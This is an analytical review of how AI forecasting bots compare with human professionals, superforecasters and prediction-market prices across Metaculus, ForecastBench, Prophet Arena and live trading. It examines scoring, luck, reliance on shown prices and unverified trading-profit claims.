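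The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. A year earlier they had trailed on all three types, by 14.8, 32.9 and 23.2 points respectively. Metaculus advises against giving these figures much weight, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones in spring. If the pattern is real, though, the bots came so close because of the numeric questions, and ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions.

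Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and the tenth finished behind two. In summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Two features of the ranking favour the Pros, which helps explain why it differs from the near-equal team scores. First, the Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each could draw on the judgment of the other nine. A bot benefited from other bots' forecasts only when Metaculus combined them. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Second, the ranking adds up points, which penalises missed questions. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average score would have put it fifth, though that average was very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points.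 Metaculus regards the team comparison as more rigorous than the ranking.

### Larger teams and better software

In spring, adding bots improved the team's performance until it had about ten members, after which performance began to fall. In summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots pull the median away from the strong ones. In addition, more than 60 of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and ran the same prompt, so their errors would tend to coincide instead of cancelling out.

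Metaculus's own bots also help separate the LLM's contribution from that of the software around it, often called scaffolding. A typical one searches the internet, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combines the answers. For a while, these simple bots could compete with anything outside developers built. One won the bot contest in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second out of 96 in the next contest. The best bot of this type placed 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, when for the first time no Metaculus bot of any kind made the top ten.

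The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, is more elaborate. According to its developer, it runs several research tools in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines forecasts from repeated runs. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that season.

By then, developers had largely stopped competing on the choice of model. In autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 who answered Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* used one of the leading LLMs. The survey concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. The May review found that the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while the underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. It therefore estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to around nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably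 somewhat high, because it relies on the season's winners, who tend to have been lucky as well as good. Alexander put the lag of general-purpose models at about six months in November 2026.

It is less clear which parts of the software matter. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found that none had a statistically significant link to performance after correcting for the number of tests.

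Simple bots forecast less accurately than elaborate ones, so the best bots' results can't be assumed to hold for AI in general. In May 2026, the best LLM using Metaculus's standard prompt still trailed the Pros by about 16 points on a separate FutureEval leaderboard, and a linear projection showed such simple bots overtaking the Pros around June 2027. The near-equal team scores of 2026 came from the ten best bots in a field of 173 or more. Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from a larger field, since the best ten of 274 bots will tend to be stronger than the best ten of 96.

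The same review says that Metaculus's staff distrust claims, based on backtests, that AI has matched superforecasters, and that they would like to see the systems behind those claims enter live contests. A bot from Cassi, the company near the top of ForecastBench, came sixth in the spring bot contest.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete as individuals on the same leaderboard. Metaculus (2026) describes it as open to new and experienced forecasters, with fresh questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. A season has about fifty questions.

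In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI from Preseen came third. By 20 August, de Neufville reported, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Alexander cited this result in November alongside ForecastBench's.

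First place in an open contest is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as skilled, and fifty questions leave plenty of room for luck. If ten AI systems and ten people, all equally skilled, competed, AI systems would take the top two places about 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). The team comparison avoids this problem because Metaculus chooses both teams without looking at the questions it compares them on.

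A rank also depends on who else takes part. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the lower half. The more than 1,000 entrants who forecast fewer questions all finished below it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* acknowledged that luck played a role in the spring Cup, but still inferred from the results that people and AI were in "a statistical dead heat". A ranking decided partly by luck can't establish a dead heat. De Neufville, who has a professional interest in AI doing well, was more careful, calling the Cup results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

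Laertes, the bot leading the Cup in August, and the bot from the company Mantic, then in fifth place, had both already qualified for the spring team that nearly matched the Pros. Their records across two contests with different questions are better evidence of skill than the September win alone, because repeated success is harder to attribute to luck.

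## Prophet Arena and the comparison with market prices

Professional forecasters are expensive, so Metaculus can compare bots with them on only about 100 questions a season. Market prices are an attractive alternative for comparison because they are free to collect and exist for thousands of events.

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 80% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 60% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, so the price is roughly an average of traders' beliefs. Such averages are usually good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally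 matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas.

As with a crowd forecast, an AI can match the market by repeating the price. To beat the market, it has to know or infer something that traders missed, and they often miss little. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in January 2026, Kalshi, a US exchange for these contracts, showed a 99% chance that interest rates would stay the same. Fortune (2026) reported this as 99% of traders, but Kalshi's percentages come from prices. If rates stay the same, a price of 99% has a Brier score of 0.0001, so a perfect forecast would score only 0.0001 better.

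### How Prophet Arena works

Prophet Arena is a live benchmark that Haifeng Xu's laboratory at the University of Chicago launched in 2025. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, set out its design and first results, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. An "event" in their terms is a question such as who will win the NBA championship, and it contains a separate yes-or-no market for each possible answer. The benchmark works as follows:

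1. Each day the software takes 20 unresolved events from Kalshi, favouring popular ones and a mix of subjects.
2. It schedules several forecasts for each event, each halfway between the previous forecast and the closing time. An event eight days away would get forecasts at eight, four, two and one days, and so on down to a minimum gap.
3. At each of these times, OpenAI's GPT-4o searches the web for ten relevant sources and summarises them. The software adds the latest Kalshi prices.
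4. Every LLM receives the same material and gives a probability for each market, with a short explanation.
5. Once the event resolves, the software scores the probabilities.

Prophet Arena gives all the models the same search results, so it measures how well they use information but not their ability to find it. Entrants on ForecastBench's tournament board and on Metaculus run their own searches.

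Yang and colleagues score forecasts in three ways. The first is the Brier score, averaged within each event and then across events, so that an event with 50 markets counts no more than an event with two. The second is calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probability and how often such forecasts come true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, for example if it gives 50% to both an event with a true chance of 90% and one with a true chance of 10%. The third measure is the return from simulated bets. The software stakes $1 on every market, betting "yes" if the model's probability is above the price and "no" if it is below. An average return of 1.00 means breaking even.

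### Scores against the market

The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 markets between them. About 76% of the events were sports. Yang and colleagues tested 23 LLMs, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. They left out forecasts made in the last three hours, when traders may be watching the match. The table gives a selection.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
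|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.959 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.982 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |

GPT-5's lead over the market is 0.003, and each score has a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5 was also the best of 23 entries, so some of its lead is probably luck. The result supports a claim that the strongest LLMs of 2025 were about level with the market, but those models were given the market price. In a test by Yang and colleagues on a sample of 100 events, models given only the price did almost as well on average as models given the price and the news, and models given neither did worst. A good part of the models' accuracy therefore came from the market price they were compared with.

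GPT-5's lead over the market grew when Yang and colleagues cut sports to a quarter of the events to check whether the mix of subjects mattered. GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149. They used this check to show that the ranking of models was stable, but GPT-5 may also have improved on the market price more in politics and entertainment than in sport. The subset had only 152 events, so this is weak evidence.

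No model made money. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, losing about two cents on the dollar, and breaking even is within its nine-cent margin of error. GPT-5 lost nearly six cents, with a margin of about four.

*Prediction Market Betting*, an undated page from the AI company Lightning Rod, lists the company's own Foresight V3 first on Prophet Arena's live leaderboard, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The ranking is not current, since those two models date from late 2025, and first place among AI models doesn't show that a model beats the market. FutureX, another live benchmark, has AI agents predict an outcome instead of giving a probability, so it is less useful for comparisons with market prices.

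### Where the models fell short

Several leading LLMs were more accurate than the market long before an event resolved, but the market improved faster as resolution approached and overtook them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to traders' quicker response to breaking news. The models also hedged. On markets that resolved "yes", most gave lower probabilities than the market price implied, and Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100% even when traders were almost certain.

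The team tested the models' memory by asking them about 100 Kalshi events from before their training cut-offs. When asked which song topped the US chart on 13 July 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right song but took the answer from the chart dated 15 July. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout made worse errors on various weather and politics events that they claimed to recognise, where nearly all the details they gave were false. GPT-5 was right about every economics and politics event it claimed to remember. Nobody has measured how much faulty memory of past events harms forecasts of new ones.

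News didn't always improve the forecasts. On two near-identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart, adding web sources improved the forecasts on one day and worsened them on the other. The paper is inconsistent about which day was which. One of the source lists mixed ordinary reporting with automated prediction sites, whose estimates ran from about $83,000 to $122,000.

The models differed most in how well they combined evidence into a judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 graded their written reasoning from 1 to 5, and human raters who checked 170 of its gradings differed from it by less than half a point on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same for choosing sources and extracting evidence, but for combining the evidence GPT-5 scored 4.14 and Gemini 3.19.

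### Why a worse forecaster can make money

Rankings by Brier score and betting return differ because a bet pays whenever the forecaster is on the right side of the price, however far off the forecast is. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who says 90% when an event's true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents.

The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33, and the market's is 0.25, so the forecaster is less accurate. But the forecaster's 90% is above the market price, so the forecaster buys a contract for 50 cents that is worth 60 cents on average, and makes 10 cents on average.

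Yang and colleagues add a rival forecaster who says 45%. The rival's expected score is 0.2625, much better than the other forecaster's 0.33. But 45% is below the market price, so the rival bets on "no", paying 50 cents for a contract with an expected value of 40 cents.

A short formula connects accuracy with profit. Let *p* be the forecast, *q* the price and *r* the true probability, and suppose the forecaster buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or sells if that number is negative. Ignoring trading costs, the expected profit is

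2(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *q*) = [(*q* − *r*)² − (*p* − *r*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the market on this score and sizes bets this way always has a positive expected profit. A forecaster with a worse score than the market can still profit by disagreeing strongly with the price. In the example, the advantage is −0.08 and the last term is 0.16, which leaves a profit of 0.08. Gu and colleagues prove a version for any proper scoring rule, with a deduction for the way a large order moves the price against the buyer.

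Prophet Arena stakes one dollar on each bet, however far the model's forecast is from the market price. A model that is slightly less accurate than the market on nine questions and much more accurate on a tenth can therefore have the better Brier score overall and still lose money, so trading profit and forecasting accuracy need separate tests. This may partly explain why GPT-5 lost money with a score as good as the market's.

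### The price shown on ForecastBench

ForecastBench raises the same problem as Prophet Arena, since it gives both people and tournament entrants a price with each market question. In 2025, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown. In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that FRI had announced parity without examining whether the newer systems also rely on the price.

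In August 2026 the pseudonymous writer Dominus calculated that repeating the shown price on every market question would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index. FRI runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Seeing the price raised the models from barely better than always answering 50% to a respectable score, but copying it would have scored higher, so their changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate on average. However, these models had no search tools, so they were adjusting prices set by traders who had seen the news.

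Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters' median (75.6) did better than copying the market price shown. Copying the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later, would have scored only 72.26. Simple copying therefore can't account for Cassi's score, though a system that combined prices from several markets might come somewhat closer to it.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

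Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the scores behind it use the fresher price from the due date, which no forecaster had been given. The fresher price is harder to beat. Over 3,175 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the shown price, so an entry that copied the shown price would count as worse than the market. The test therefore does not show whether some entries reliably beat the price they were given. In a simpler count that uses the shown price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying it.

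Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the due-date price. Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these two results uncorrected because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it had done well on largely the same questions.

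A forecast can match the market price without copying it. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with most of those prices. One anonymous entry among the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and the system could have repeated the price it was shown, looked up a live one or reached the same answer independently. The superforecasters also used the price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

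Dominus credits FRI with disclosing all the underlying effects first, but complains about people who quote the scores without that context. Dominus proposes drawing the copying score as a line on the leaderboard, which would take FRI little effort and show readers how much each forecaster added beyond copying.

### The Financial Times's test on interest rates

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in a backtest starting from November 2024 with controls on what the AI could already know. According to Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market because it relied heavily on trackers of market prices, as its written reasoning showed. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong. Its columnist Tim Harford writes in *AI can forecast the future.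 Should we let it?* (2026) that AI systems don't beat the market on rate decisions, "although they're no worse".

Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes an earlier finding by the *Financial Times* journalist Joel Suss that superforecasters beat the market on the Fed's rate decisions in 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time.

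Such differences barely change the Brier score. A forecast of 92% for something that happens scores 0.0064, against zero for a forecast of 100%. The Fed also meets only eight times a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions, most of them easy to predict by the final week. Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid repeating the market's overreactions. That is true of a system built to follow the trackers, but not necessarily of one that treats the price as one piece of evidence among several. On ForecastBench, Cassi's system appears to have improved on the market price.

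### Trading profits as evidence

If an AI can find mistakes in market prices, it should be able to make money from them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in July 2026 that Preseen's founder described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, the company that had criticised the superhuman claims of 2024, told Alexander it was beating the stock market by 25%, and he believed both accounts.

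Both accounts come from people selling AI forecasts, and neither is backed by published trading records. Selection is also a problem, because founders whose bots lost money have little reason to mention it at a conference. This matters a lot for the stock-market claim, since plenty of funds beat the market by 25% at some point through luck. It matters less for the Kalshi claim, because luck is a poor explanation for turning $35 into $2 million, if the account is accurate and complete. That would mean multiplying the stake about 57,000 times, and in a fair game no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing so.

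Trading and forecasting are different skills. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can work through hundreds of markets a week, so a bot no more accurate than a good human forecaster could become rich by betting only where the price was plainly wrong. ForecastBench and Metaculus score entrants on every question, so a forecaster can't choose the easy ones.

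General-purpose models have fared badly when trading publicly with real money. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi without human help from 12 January to 9 March 2026. GLM-4.7 lost 16.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%. A version of Grok 4.20 lost 20.0%, although a preview of Grok 4.20 was the basis for one of ForecastBench's two leading AI entries that January. Eight weeks is a short trial, but the losses cast doubt on the idea that any leading model can now beat the market unaided. Gu and colleagues had more success in a month of live trading on Kalshi with their own rule for sizing bets. They call the results encouraging but preliminary, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

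Preseen's founder told Alexander that a second run like the first was impossible, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest. The more trading AI systems do, the more a comparison with the market price becomes a comparison with other AI, though Yang and colleagues treat the price as the consensus of human traders.
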